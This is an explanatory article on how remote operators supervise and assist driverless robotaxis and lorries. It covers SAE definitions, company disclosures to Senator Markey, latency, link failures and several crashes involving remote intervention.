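# Remote human supervision of autonomous vehicles: minor failures, responsibility and cybersecurity

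## What does it mean to be on the loop of a driverless vehicle?

A driverless vehicle is a car, lorry or shuttle that software drives on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers around a city. In February 2026 the American company Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles providing more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). When a vehicle's software meets something it cannot resolve, people in operations centres, sometimes on another continent, look through the vehicle's cameras and help. They answer questions, suggest a way round an obstacle, approve a plan and, rarely, move a stuck vehicle a short distance. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) uses "remote operator" for anyone who gives a vehicle this kind of input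 from afar, though most companies have their own names for the job.

Writers on automation often describe remote operators as "on the loop", meaning that they oversee a system that acts by itself. They can correct the system but do not have to approve each action. Some operators watch the vehicles, as the phrase suggests, while others see nothing of a vehicle until a request arrives. This difference affects safety because only an operator who is watching can catch a mistake that the software has missed.

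On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about the work of remote operators to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven companies replied between 17 February and 26 March, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, sets out the findings. The companies' published letters, beginning with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, are the main source on what remote operators do in practice, but every company withheld how often its vehicles need help.

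### What the vehicle does by itself

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Use of the taxonomy is voluntary, and SAE describes the levels as technical categories with no legal force.

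The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. This task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, recognising and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. SAE classes steering and braking as operational and planning a manoeuvre as tactical. Choosing a destination or departure time is strategic and is not part of the dynamic driving task.

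At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road and correct the software. At Level 3 the software does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request. Robotaxis are Level 4, where the ADS performs both the whole driving task and the fallback "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene". The fallback is the response when something breaks or the vehicle is about to leave the conditions it can handle. Level 5 would be the same with no limit on conditions.

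Those limits make up the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. In one of SAE's examples, a lorry carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on specified roads. If the trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash, without human help. Depending on the failure and the circumstances, SAE accepts either parking on the hard shoulder or stopping in the lane.

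By definition, a Level 4 vehicle needs no remote human to keep it safe. It does not have to finish every trip either, as long as it can come to a safe stop. But a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane strands its passengers and blocks the traffic behind it, and somebody has to get it moving again. Remote staff can often do that without the cost and delay of sending someone to the vehicle. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* presents this benefit as central to the job.

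### In, on and out of the loop

The word "loop" may come from control theory, according to *Let Me Take Over*, an article on human control of AI systems. A control system measures its state, adjusts itself towards a target and measures again. A driver who keeps a car in its lane does the same with eyes and hands. Once a machine takes over the adjusting, the person is outside the cycle, setting the goals and stepping in when something goes wrong, which engineers call supervisory control. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes how automation pushed operators in aircraft cockpits and power plants into a monitoring role, in which they risk losing their understanding of what the system is doing.

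*Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments* recounts how people operated machines remotely in war zones, nuclear sites and space, where a human could not safely go. The article also gives the commercial reason for operating road vehicles remotely: they will not all need help at the same moment, so a company can hope to employ fewer operators than it has vehicles.

One traffic situation illustrates the three positions a person can take. A stopped delivery van blocks the lane, and the only way past it is across a solid centre line into the path of oncoming traffic.

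A driver who checks for oncoming cars and steers round the van is in the loop. So is a person whose car plans a path round the van but waits for them to press a button before moving. In both cases the car doesn't go round the van until the person acts.

A person is on the loop when, for example, a car pulls out by itself to pass a van while they watch the road with a foot near the brake. They can stop the car if a cyclist appears whom the software has missed, but if they do nothing, the car carries on past the van.

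A person who is out of the loop is reading email while the car passes the van. The brake pedal still works, but the person has no reason to press it because they do not know that anything is happening.

Merat (2019), in *The Out of the Loop Concept*, based a definition for driving on whether the driver is in physical control of the vehicle and how far the driver monitors the situation. The definition followed meetings between specialists from universities, research institutions and industry. On this account, monitoring separates a person on the loop from one who is out of it, even if both can intervene. Writers on AI policy use the term more loosely. *Let Me Take Over* notes that an expert group's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list "human-on-the-loop" among several mechanisms of oversight, and that in such settings the loop can cover a system's whole life, from development to deployment.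 In that broad sense, an engineer who reviews yesterday's trips might count as being on the loop, although the review comes too late to prevent a collision on those trips.

### Driving, assisting and monitoring from a distance

SAE sorts remote work by what the person does to the vehicle, which is a different question from how closely the person is watching.

Remote driving means that a distant person performs some or all of the dynamic driving task, or the fallback, in real time. In the street with the van, the person would sit at a desk and use camera images to steer the car round the obstacle. A remote driver can override the ADS's steering and speed. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that a trip that started at Level 4 drops to Level 1 or 2 if a remote driver has to rescue it. Many people call remote driving "teleoperation", a word that SAE International avoids because its meaning varies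 so widely between authors.

In remote assistance, by contrast, the ADS keeps doing all the driving. When it meets a situation it cannot manage, a distant person gives it information or advice so that the trip can continue. In one of SAE's two examples, a vehicle reaches unannounced roadworks and a person supplies a new path around them. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a person looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. For the van, the assistant might confirm that the driver is unloading and will not move soon, and mark a path across the centre line. The ADS would still choose when to go, do the steering and brake for oncoming cars.

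The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme affiliated with SAE, took up this distinction in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). The document describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle", and gives examples of what may trigger a request. AutoVision News adds that the consortium separates remote assistance from dispatch, customer support and remote monitoring, and treats it as not critical to safety. Remote assistants are not supposed to notice a danger and step in. Companies differ somewhat in how requests and responses pass between the vehicle and the assistant, but all seven told the Senate that their software refuses unsafe advice.

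Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, belongs to the consortium that wrote this definition, and Interiano, the company's head of government relations, told Markey that Aurora "led the charge" to define the function. Companies with a strong interest in being classed as advisers rather than drivers therefore helped to draw the line between the two. The definition also has a weakness, because classifying objects is, as Bogdoll and colleagues observe, part of the driving task, which the ADS is meant to perform alone. The person who identifies the empty bag is therefore already doing a little of the driving. The dispute over where advice ends and driving begins becomes serious when the advice is wrong.

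Remote monitoring is the least settled of the three terms. J3016 defines several kinds of monitoring but does not define remote monitoring. The clearest short definition is in EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), slides from a European symposium that drew on the AVSC document and on French work. The definition covers watching a vehicle's state, continuously or at intervals, to find problems and respond promptly. For example, someone is doing remote monitoring when they see on a map of the fleet that one car has not moved for several minutes and open its cameras before any request arrives.

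British usage draws the boundary between remote monitoring and remote driving differently. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote monitoring as continual oversight of one or more vehicles from beyond line of sight, but it counts watching the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving. Under that wording, an operator who watches the road ready to press a stop button is a driver, even if they never press it. SAE's definition is less clear, because it includes watching the road as one component of the driving task, but the examples of remote driving it lists are braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear.

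The jobs are sometimes combined. For slow driverless shuttles and delivery vehicles on fixed routes, BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems* combines monitoring, assistance and remote driving "under very limited conditions" in a single function. Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found that standards bodies and companies were using the terms inconsistently, and the problem has continued since. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to a United Nations working group that had failed to agree on definitions. The proposal would declare that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing.

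### Watching, or on call

The letters to Markey show that "on the loop" is a poor description of much of the work. The companies were describing themselves to a critic, and each had reason to play down the role of its human staff, but the letters are fairly specific about who watches what.

Waymo is the clearest case. It wrote in its letter that its agents are "not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles". They wait in a shared pool. When the ADS sends a request, an agent with the right certification receives it, usually handles it in seconds and returns to the pool to take a request from another car. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former US Navy pilot, objected to Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole duration. Waymo's staffing makes the claim believable. It had about 70 agents on duty at any one time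 in February 2026, so with the whole fleet on the road, each agent would have had more than 40 vehicles to watch.

By Merat's test, a Waymo agent is out of the loop of any particular car for almost the entire shift. A request brings the agent partly into the loop to answer one question about one car. Even then, the ADS usually resolves the matter before the agent answers, and it can discard the advice. "On call" describes this job better than "on the loop" does. SAE International's J3016 explains the role of the standby driver at Level 3 with a comparison that is also useful here: a person who becomes aware of a ringing telephone was not necessarily monitoring it. J3016 calls this readiness receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring.

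When a pool of remote agents responds to calls from vehicles, the arrangement depends on each vehicle calling when it needs help. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that frequent calls for assistance are not a safety problem in themselves. He saw the danger in a vehicle that fails to call when it should and is "driving confused without realizing it". Someone watching that vehicle might notice, but an agent in the pool has no way to know without a call.

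Taken at face value, Zoox's account of its remote staff, whom it calls tacticians, comes closer to the usual picture of people on the loop. They monitor the robotaxis in the fleet, but Zoox insists in its letter that they are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. However, Zoox did not explain whether tacticians follow the road around each car or only details such as its position and status. They could catch a driving error only if they followed the road.

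Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will, so they are on call like Waymo's agents. Unlike Waymo's agents, they can take direct control of a car, briefly and at low speed, as a last resort. An operator who does so becomes a remote driver under SAE's definition and is fully in the loop.

At May Mobility and Motional, a person can go within a minute from having no involvement with a vehicle to helping decide its next manoeuvre. May Mobility's vehicles propose driving choices that may go beyond their pre-approved behaviour, and a remote assistant suggests or approves one. Motional's vehicles stop, send a proposed plan and wait for an agent to approve it or offer another path. For that decision the human is in the loop, or very nearly, since the ADS still checks that the manoeuvre is safe before the vehicle moves.

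The companies' own wording does little to clear this up. Motional told Markey that it does not use "Remote Assistance Operators", then described people who do much the same work under the name "Remote Vehicle Assistance". Nuro refers in its letter to remote assistants who "supervise vehicles", although SAE reserves that verb for a human driver who must watch a Level 1 or 2 system and correct it. Nuro maintains in the same letter that its software is the only driver.

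## What happens when a vehicle asks for help?

A robotaxi might contact a human when it reaches roadworks with oddly arranged cones and its software cannot tell which lane they close. Waymo's blog post *Fleet response* (2024) gives this example. The car sends a question to an operations centre, where a person looks at the scene and answers. The software then compares the answer with what the car's sensors now detect before it acts.

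### One request from start to finish

The request starts on board, where the vehicle's software has to detect a problem. Sometimes the software lacks information, as with the cones. At other times it detects the road well enough but isn't permitted to use it. Motional's *Smart Choices* (2023) mentions cars that stop because the only way forward crosses a lane divider, which their programming forbids. *Vehicle Control and Guidance* (Caldwell, Gogna and colleagues, 2020), a Zoox patent application, describes a similar trigger, in which a scenario breaks one of the vehicle's operating constraints.

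Waymo's cars also request help when they could continue without it, which the company called a safety redundancy in its letter to Markey. A raw count of requests, if Waymo published one, would therefore overstate how often its cars get stuck.

While a Waymo car waits for help, its automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving and looking for its own solution. Motional's cars first make a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, so most of their exchanges with staff happen at a standstill or very low speed.

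The operations centre then has to find someone to handle the request, which at Waymo means an agent with the right certification. *A Path Forward* (Butron, 2022), an engineer's account of Motional's system, describes how the company ranks requests by priority. Crashes and scenes with emergency vehicles come first. The ranking also depends on whether the car has a passenger, how long it has been stuck, and whether it has merely stopped in a traffic jam.

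The person who takes the request has not seen what led up to it. One participant in *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) described an operator as landing in the scene "from nowhere", and so liked having the local road signs on the screen. Waymo's agents get live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and they can rewind the feeds. Zoox's staff can also hear audio from the vehicle's microphones and see the ADS's planned next action. Motional gives its agents only the exterior cameras and sensors, with no view or sound from the cabin.

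The vehicle checks the answer when it arrives, since the scene may have changed. According to Motional, an agent needs only seconds to draw a path, but a pedestrian may step off the kerb in that time. The car then stays put while it and the agent look for another solution. May Mobility told Markey that its ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. In a video that Waymo cited in its letter, the car delays following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car reverses to make room, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so.

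If no advice works, the vehicle stays where it is until the company's field staff reach it. The company can learn from the record of advice that does work. Butron explains that a path drawn by a person, together with the sensor data from that moment, can train software to propose a path the next time. Motional told Markey that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, a drop it credits to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so these percentages show a change in the kind of help its cars need but not how much help they need overall.

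### What the operator can send back

The shortest answer a remote operator can give is a yes, a no or a label. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, gives two examples of questions that can be answered this way: whether a traffic light is red, and whether the car may go past a stopped school bus. Other questions matter less, such as whether the cabin is clean. In Tener and Lanir's design, an operator can also select an object on the screen and label it as free space, a static object or a moving one. The answer changes the ADS's picture of the road, and the ADS then plans again. The operator does not choose a path in any of these cases.

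These small answers are the hardest for the vehicle to check. It can compare a drawn path with the obstacles its sensors detect and reject the path if it would hit one. But if it asked about a traffic light because its software could not classify the light, it may have nothing reliable to compare the reply with. Markey's office points out that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. The companies' assurance that the ADS rejects unsafe advice is therefore more convincing for drawn paths than for information about the scene.

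A second way to answer is to approve the vehicle's own plan, as remote agents do at Motional and May Mobility. A Motional agent who prefers a different plan might suggest two lane changes in a row to get round a congested pick-up area. In unusual cases, such as an emergency scene, the agent may also direct the car to move or to stop safely.

An operator can also supply the path. At Motional, the operator draws a line that the car follows until it is clear of the obstruction. Zoox's patent application describes waypoints for the vehicle to pass through, some with a direction for it to face. A Waymo agent may mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Waymo's cars don't normally cross private driveways, for example, but on one blocked, narrow street an agent's guidance helped a car cross one to make room for a lorry.

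Nuro disclosed the least about its design, describing the help only as "limited, structured input". Aurora was nearly as brief. Interiano compared the advice from Aurora's specialists to what a dispatcher gives a human lorry driver, and gave an unusual road closure as an example.

The table compares the designs, using the companies' letters and the figures they later gave Markey's office. The delays are for one-way transmission.

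| Company | What the operator can send | Reported delay | If the link fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information or advice | None given | Lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Approval or a suggestion | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Not described |
| Motional | Approval or another path | 300 ms to the operator; 80 ms back | Car moves to or keeps a safe position and stops |
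| Nuro | "Limited, structured input" | 200 ms | Vehicle comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advice, a new path, set commands; direct control as a last resort | None given | Not described |
| Waymo | Answers, lane closures, a proposed path | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Car drives on to a suitable place and pulls over |
| Zoox | An assessment of the scene or a suggested path | Worst case 333 ms | Car can operate without the link and can pull over |

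### Choosing from paths the vehicle proposes

Drawing a path takes time and care, so researchers have looked for ways to let the vehicle work out the path's shape. *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) presents a system for cars that can continue only by breaking one of their own restrictions.

The car adds the obstacle to its detailed map and temporarily allows routes through places it normally avoids, such as parking areas and pavements. It also considers crossing a solid line. A search then finds up to three routes, because a longer list could overwhelm the operator. A second planner turns each route into a path the car can physically drive, since cars cannot move sideways. The operator sees each path with icons showing which restrictions it would relax, picks one, and sends the choice back. The car checks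 that the choice is valid before moving, and it can still stop and ask again at any point.

The search ranks routes by a cost that combines length with how acceptable the ground is. For each stretch of road the cost is

c = w₁d + w₂/p

where d is the distance, p is a preference score and the two weights set the balance between them. A low score makes a stretch expensive. Suppose both weights are 1, a detour over a parking area is 40 m long with a score of 0.1, and a detour over the pavement is 30 m long with a score of 0.02. The parking area costs 40 + 10 = 50 and the pavement costs 30 + 50 = 80, so the system recommends the longer route. The formula has an awkward feature. If a stretch needs two exceptions, their scores add up, and read literally this makes the stretch cheaper than if it needed only one of them.

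Majstorović and Diermeyer ran their system only in simulators, on fairly simple scenes, and did not test it on operators. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) did test the general idea on people. They asked 23 volunteers to guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks by choosing a path that the system offered, clicking to place waypoints, or dragging the mouse to draw a line. Each volunteer used all three methods, with one to four cars asking for help at once and 120 seconds to deal with them all.

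Choosing a path scored 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, against 65 for waypoints and 58 for drawing. Volunteers also rated it the least demanding, and the cars stayed closer to the middle of their lanes with this method. Volunteers left the most requests unfinished when drawing, especially with four cars waiting.

The volunteers had no experience of remote operation, and the researchers deliberately left out network delay. The simulation also assumed that the car could always find suitable paths, which probably matters most for the result. A car that needs permission to cross a line may well have a good path ready. But if its perception of the scene is wrong, all the paths it suggests may be bad, and the operator will still need a way to draw a better one.

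### Giving the vehicle commands

Another approach uses a set of commands instead of lines on a map. In *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tener and Lanir, 2024), 17 people with experience of remote operation or of developing such systems proposed the commands they would use in ten situations, such as a fallen tree, an animal in the road and heavy traffic at a junction. Their suggestions included "continue" (51 mentions), "reroute" (45), "pull over" (41) and "bypass" (39). Many others did not involve steering, such as speaking to a passenger or calling the police.

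The most frequent request, with 72 mentions, was to take manual control. This may be partly because the participants had mostly learned the job on vehicles that people drive remotely. But five of the seven who reviewed draft screens preferred manual control for merging into heavy traffic because an operator might need to change an action halfway through.

Even simple commands were ambiguous. Participants disagreed about what "progress slowly" should do. The car could creep forward until someone stopped it, or it could move a fixed distance, and one participant suggested defining the command as half a metre followed by a stop. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that designers must formalise guidance so that a vehicle can interpret it safely and without ambiguity. A command for a vehicle needs an agreed distance, speed and stopping condition, which a human driver told to "go slowly" would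 fill in from experience.

Tener and Lanir then built a more complete tablet version with 175 linked screens and showed it to 14 experts in *Guiding, not Driving*. All but one considered such commands a realistic way to guide a vehicle. One estimated that commands would handle seven cases in ten and the rest would still need manual driving. Another objected that a plotted route is static while the world around the vehicle moves. The study is evidence that experienced operators accept the idea, but the experts only clicked through still images, so it did not test whether they would work faster or more safely with commands.

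Tesla's operators already use a short list of set commands to move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. As a last resort they can take direct control, but only from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a narrower tool for a car stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

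### How far a car travels before an answer arrives

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. It excludes the time a person needs to understand the scene and reply, which is usually far longer. Most exchanges take seconds, but Motional warned in 2023 that a particularly tricky case might stop a car for a minute.

The reported latencies are hard to compare. Waymo gave only medians, which half of its messages exceed, and Zoox gave only a worst case. Motional's link is much slower from vehicle to operator than from operator to vehicle, probably because the vehicle sends video and the operator sends a short instruction. Waymo argued that physical distance matters less than network layout, and noted that its two American sites have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that, by Waymo's own figures, latency is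 two-thirds higher for its overseas staff than for its American staff.

At 35 mph a car covers 15.6 m every second. It travels about 4 m during Waymo's median overseas latency of 250 ms, and about 8 m during May Mobility's worst-case latency of 500 ms. If the agent then takes 5 seconds to answer, the car covers another 78 m, whereas firm braking on a dry road would stop it in less than 20 m. The answer would come too late to protect a pedestrian who has just stepped out, so the ADS has to avoid collisions without help. Waymo acknowledged in its letter that it does not design help requests for collision avoidance.

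Markey's office argued that milliseconds count when a vehicle in danger needs guidance, but the remote assistant's thinking time probably counts for much more. At 35 mph, the extra 100 ms of latency to Waymo's overseas centres adds about 1.6 m of travel, while an extra second of hesitation adds about 16 m. Latency matters far more in remote driving, where it delays every control input the driver makes. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that sets a dangerous level of latency for remote assistance.

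A vehicle that stops before asking for help doesn't travel any further while it waits, but the agent may still be working from old information. In 5 seconds a pedestrian walks about 7 m, enough to cross two lanes, while the agent looks at an image that still shows the pedestrian on the pavement. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with the actual scene, even if the agent had worked from outdated images. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands.

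### When the connection drops

Most of the companies told Markey that their vehicles can reach safety without a link. A Waymo car can continue to a suitable place and pull over, and Waymo instructs its agents to escalate if delays become significant. If a whole centre goes down, Waymo's system passes the work to another site. Aurora requires that a specialist's failure to respond, for whatever reason, should not affect the lorry's safety. Tesla's system checks the quality of the connection before it accepts any command.

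Markey's office took the practice of stopping as proof that the vehicles depend on remote staff, while Motional said its own vehicles stop out of an abundance of caution. The two accounts are compatible, because a car may be able to drive safely for a while without remote staff even if its operator is unwilling to leave passengers in a vehicle that nobody can help.

Losing the connection while the operator is helping is more dangerous. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider a car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain. A remote operator guides it in, but the connection fails halfway through, leaving the ADS in a place it was not designed to handle. It might hit a worker, or brake as hard as it can and cause a rear-end collision. In earlier work, several of the same researchers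 simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle following. Based on their assumptions about braking and reaction times, they judged the manoeuvre unsafe.

SAE's J3016 requires a fallback when a vehicle leaves its design domain, but it does not settle what should happen when the signal fails here, because this car had already left its domain with the operator's help. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself, using an on-board system built for that one job. Developers would then have to prove that the car can always stop safely, instead of having to prove that a mobile network will never fail, which is close to impossible. Stopping safely is a smaller task than driving through the roadworks unaided.

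Remote assistance has an advantage over remote driving when the link fails, because the ADS is still running and already has the agreed path. If this happens while a car is on the wrong side of the road to pass a parked van, finishing the manoeuvre may be safer than stopping in front of oncoming traffic. But in Majstorović and Diermeyer's design, the car may use the extra road space only under a person's direct instruction and supervision, and that supervision ends when the link fails. In their letters, the companies do not explain what their vehicles would do then.

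## Which failures can a remote operator fix?

Remote operators can send a vehicle only information or commands, usually some seconds after the trouble began. This is enough when the vehicle is safe where it stands and needs someone to make a judgement, give permission or restart it, but not when it is about to hit someone or has lost its brakes. Operators also never hear about some failures they could fix in moments, because the software has not detected anything wrong.

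| Failure | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scene | Odd signs, a blocked lane, a police officer's hand signals | Operator interprets the scene or suggests a path |
| Minor fault | A door left open, a system that needs a reboot | Operator speaks to the passenger or restarts the system |
| Vehicle stuck in a bad place | A car at the end of a dead-end road | Operator suggests a way out or, at some companies, moves the car slowly |
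| Imminent collision | A child runs out from behind a parked car | The ADS brakes or steers away by itself |
| Failed brakes or sensors | A camera stops working | Back-up equipment stops the vehicle and a crew collects it |
| Physical obstruction | Debris wedged under the car | A crew clears it on site |
| Problem the software misses | A car drives into a fire scene | Somebody nearby calls the company, which then corrects the software |

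### Questions and small faults

Companies built remote assistance mainly for ambiguous scenes. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists questions a remote person may have to decide: what a traffic director's gestures mean, whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, and when to set off at a one-lane bridge where drivers take turns. Some answers stay valid longer than others. A strange road sign means the same thing ten seconds later, so the operator's thinking time only delays the car, but at the bridge the gap may have closed before the answer arrives.

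Static obstacles suit remote help because they stay still for as long as the operator needs. Motional's software also seems to have improved most at handling them, since they fell from about 90% of its remote interactions to about 6%. Those percentages don't show whether the cars now need less help overall. Suppose Motional's cars made 100 requests in some period of 2022, 90 of them about static obstacles. If the cars still make 10 requests of other kinds, obstacle requests have fallen to fewer than one, and the cars now need very little help. If they still make 100 requests in total, obstacle requests have fallen to 6 and all the others have risen from 10 to 94. Even with the number of requests, we would need the miles driven to calculate a rate. Waymo claimed in its letter to Markey that better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gave no numbers.

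A remote operator can easily fix minor faults as long as nobody has to touch the car. Tesla's set commands cover door locks and reboots, but none can close a door that a passenger has left open. If the passenger is still within earshot, the operator can ask them over an audio link to close it; otherwise someone has to go to the car. A reboot may clear a software fault in a parked car, but it won't repair a broken part.

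### Moving a stuck vehicle

When a vehicle stops where it should not stay and advice does not free it, Tesla lets its remote staff drive it at up to 10 mph. According to Tesla's letter, the purpose is to move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. The ADS must grant access, and the car must be travelling at 2 mph or less, although elsewhere in the letter Tesla requires a standstill. Tesla's software also checks the health of the car's systems and limits acceleration.

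Waymo's prompt for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder is much more limited. It moves the car at 2 mph, so covering ten metres takes about 11 seconds, and only specially trained agents in the United States may use it. As of February 2026, they had used it only in training, so there is no record of how it performs on public roads.

Tesla's tool does have one, at least for crashes. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) counts three reports in which a Tesla operator was driving the car remotely.

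In July 2025 a car in Austin, Texas, would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor had minor injuries and did not go to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. In January 2026 another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The operator drove straight ahead into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph, scraping the front left of the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither car was carrying passengers. In May 2026 an operator recovering a car from a dead-end road in Houston drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla reported only property damage.

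Companies do not file crash reports about remote interventions that go well. Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision therefore does not show how good the operators are. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can work out a crash rate for interventions.

All three cars hit stationary objects, and a driver in the car would probably have seen at least the fence and the barricade. Tesla's letter lists several safeguards on direct control, but not automatic braking for obstacles. The usual assurance about remote assistance is that the ADS will refuse a dangerous suggestion, but in these crashes nothing on board stopped the car in time. A speed cap doesn't prevent the operator's mistake, but it does limit the damage. The choice of cap matters even below 10 mph, because a car at 9 mph has about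 20 times the kinetic energy it has at 2 mph.

The crashes were also hard to find. Tesla named a remote operator as the driver only in the Houston report. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the January filing, lists the ADS as engaged, although its written account describes a teleoperator taking over. Anyone counting from the data fields alone would have missed this one, and Tesla kept the written accounts confidential until May 2026. In February, Markey asked all seven companies about crashes in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla skipped that question in its March reply and cited trade secrets. Only Motional answered it directly, saying it had had no such crash or near-miss.

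Keeping remote staff from driving the cars, as Waymo does, also has a drawback, because someone on site may have to move a stuck car. When the highway patrol turned all traffic around in Redwood City, California, a Waymo car carrying a passenger could not turn around. A Waymo employee wanted the officers to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders moved the company's cars, even though Waymo has a roadside team. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, complained in testimony reported by Futurism that responders "are having to be the ones to physically move" the cars. A remote driver might have freed some of these cars, but would have risked the kind of crash that Tesla reported.

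### Collisions and broken parts

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph past a queue of traffic near a school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of one of the queuing cars and hurried across the road in front of the Waymo, which braked, struck the child and stopped almost immediately, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had minor injuries. Waymo put the speed at impact at under 6 mph, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

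No remote agent could have done that braking, because a car at 17 mph covers more than 2 m during the signal's round trip alone. A lower speed on the approach might have helped, but the ADS also sets that speed. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation five days later, noting double-parked cars, a crossing guard and other children in the area.

A remote operator also cannot make up for failed hardware, in this case because the operator relies on the same equipment as the ADS. The operator sees through the vehicle's cameras, so when one fails, both lose that view. A remote driver's brake command works through the vehicle's own brakes. The vehicle therefore needs duplicate equipment on board that can bring it to a minimal risk condition. Waymo told Markey that its cars carry redundant computers and sensors.

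Once the vehicle has stopped, remote staff coordinate other people. At Waymo, the Event Response Team does this. Its members are among the company's most senior agents, all based in the United States, and they speak to the police and the rider and arrange towing. If debris is wedged beneath a car, an operator may be able to see the problem, but someone with tools has to go to the car and clear it.

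### When the software misses the problem

Remote help usually starts with a request, so it depends on the software detecting that it needs help and then waiting for an answer. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car misdiagnosed the crash and began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath, dragging them about 20 feet (6 m). Koopman explains that the car had alerted its operations centre but started moving without waiting for a response.

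Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes because it clears the lane and protects the people in the car, but here it caused further harm. A person looking through the cameras might have noticed that a pedestrian in front of the car had disappeared from view, and told the car to stay put. Waiting for a remote operator would not have guaranteed a good outcome, though. Koopman imagines one who tells the car it may pull over and then ignores the signs that it is dragging someone. He uses the example to argue that remote staff make safety decisions whatever their employers call the job. The example also shows how much the fix would have depended on one person interpreting a confusing scene correctly.

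The response in Santa Monica went better than Cruise's. After the collision, the Waymo car stayed in its lane while an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911. The agent later directed the car to the kerb, where it remained until the police came. Ideally, a person finds out what has happened before the car moves again, as happened here. But this case was easier because the child had got up and walked to the kerb.

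Waymo's cars do not always wait for staff. Waymo says in its letter that an alert asking staff to confirm a collision should reach them in about 100 milliseconds, but that the ADS is designed to pull over "with or without this confirmation". It does not explain how the software first makes sure that nobody is under the car. Waymo may well have a good method, but it was not tested in Santa Monica.

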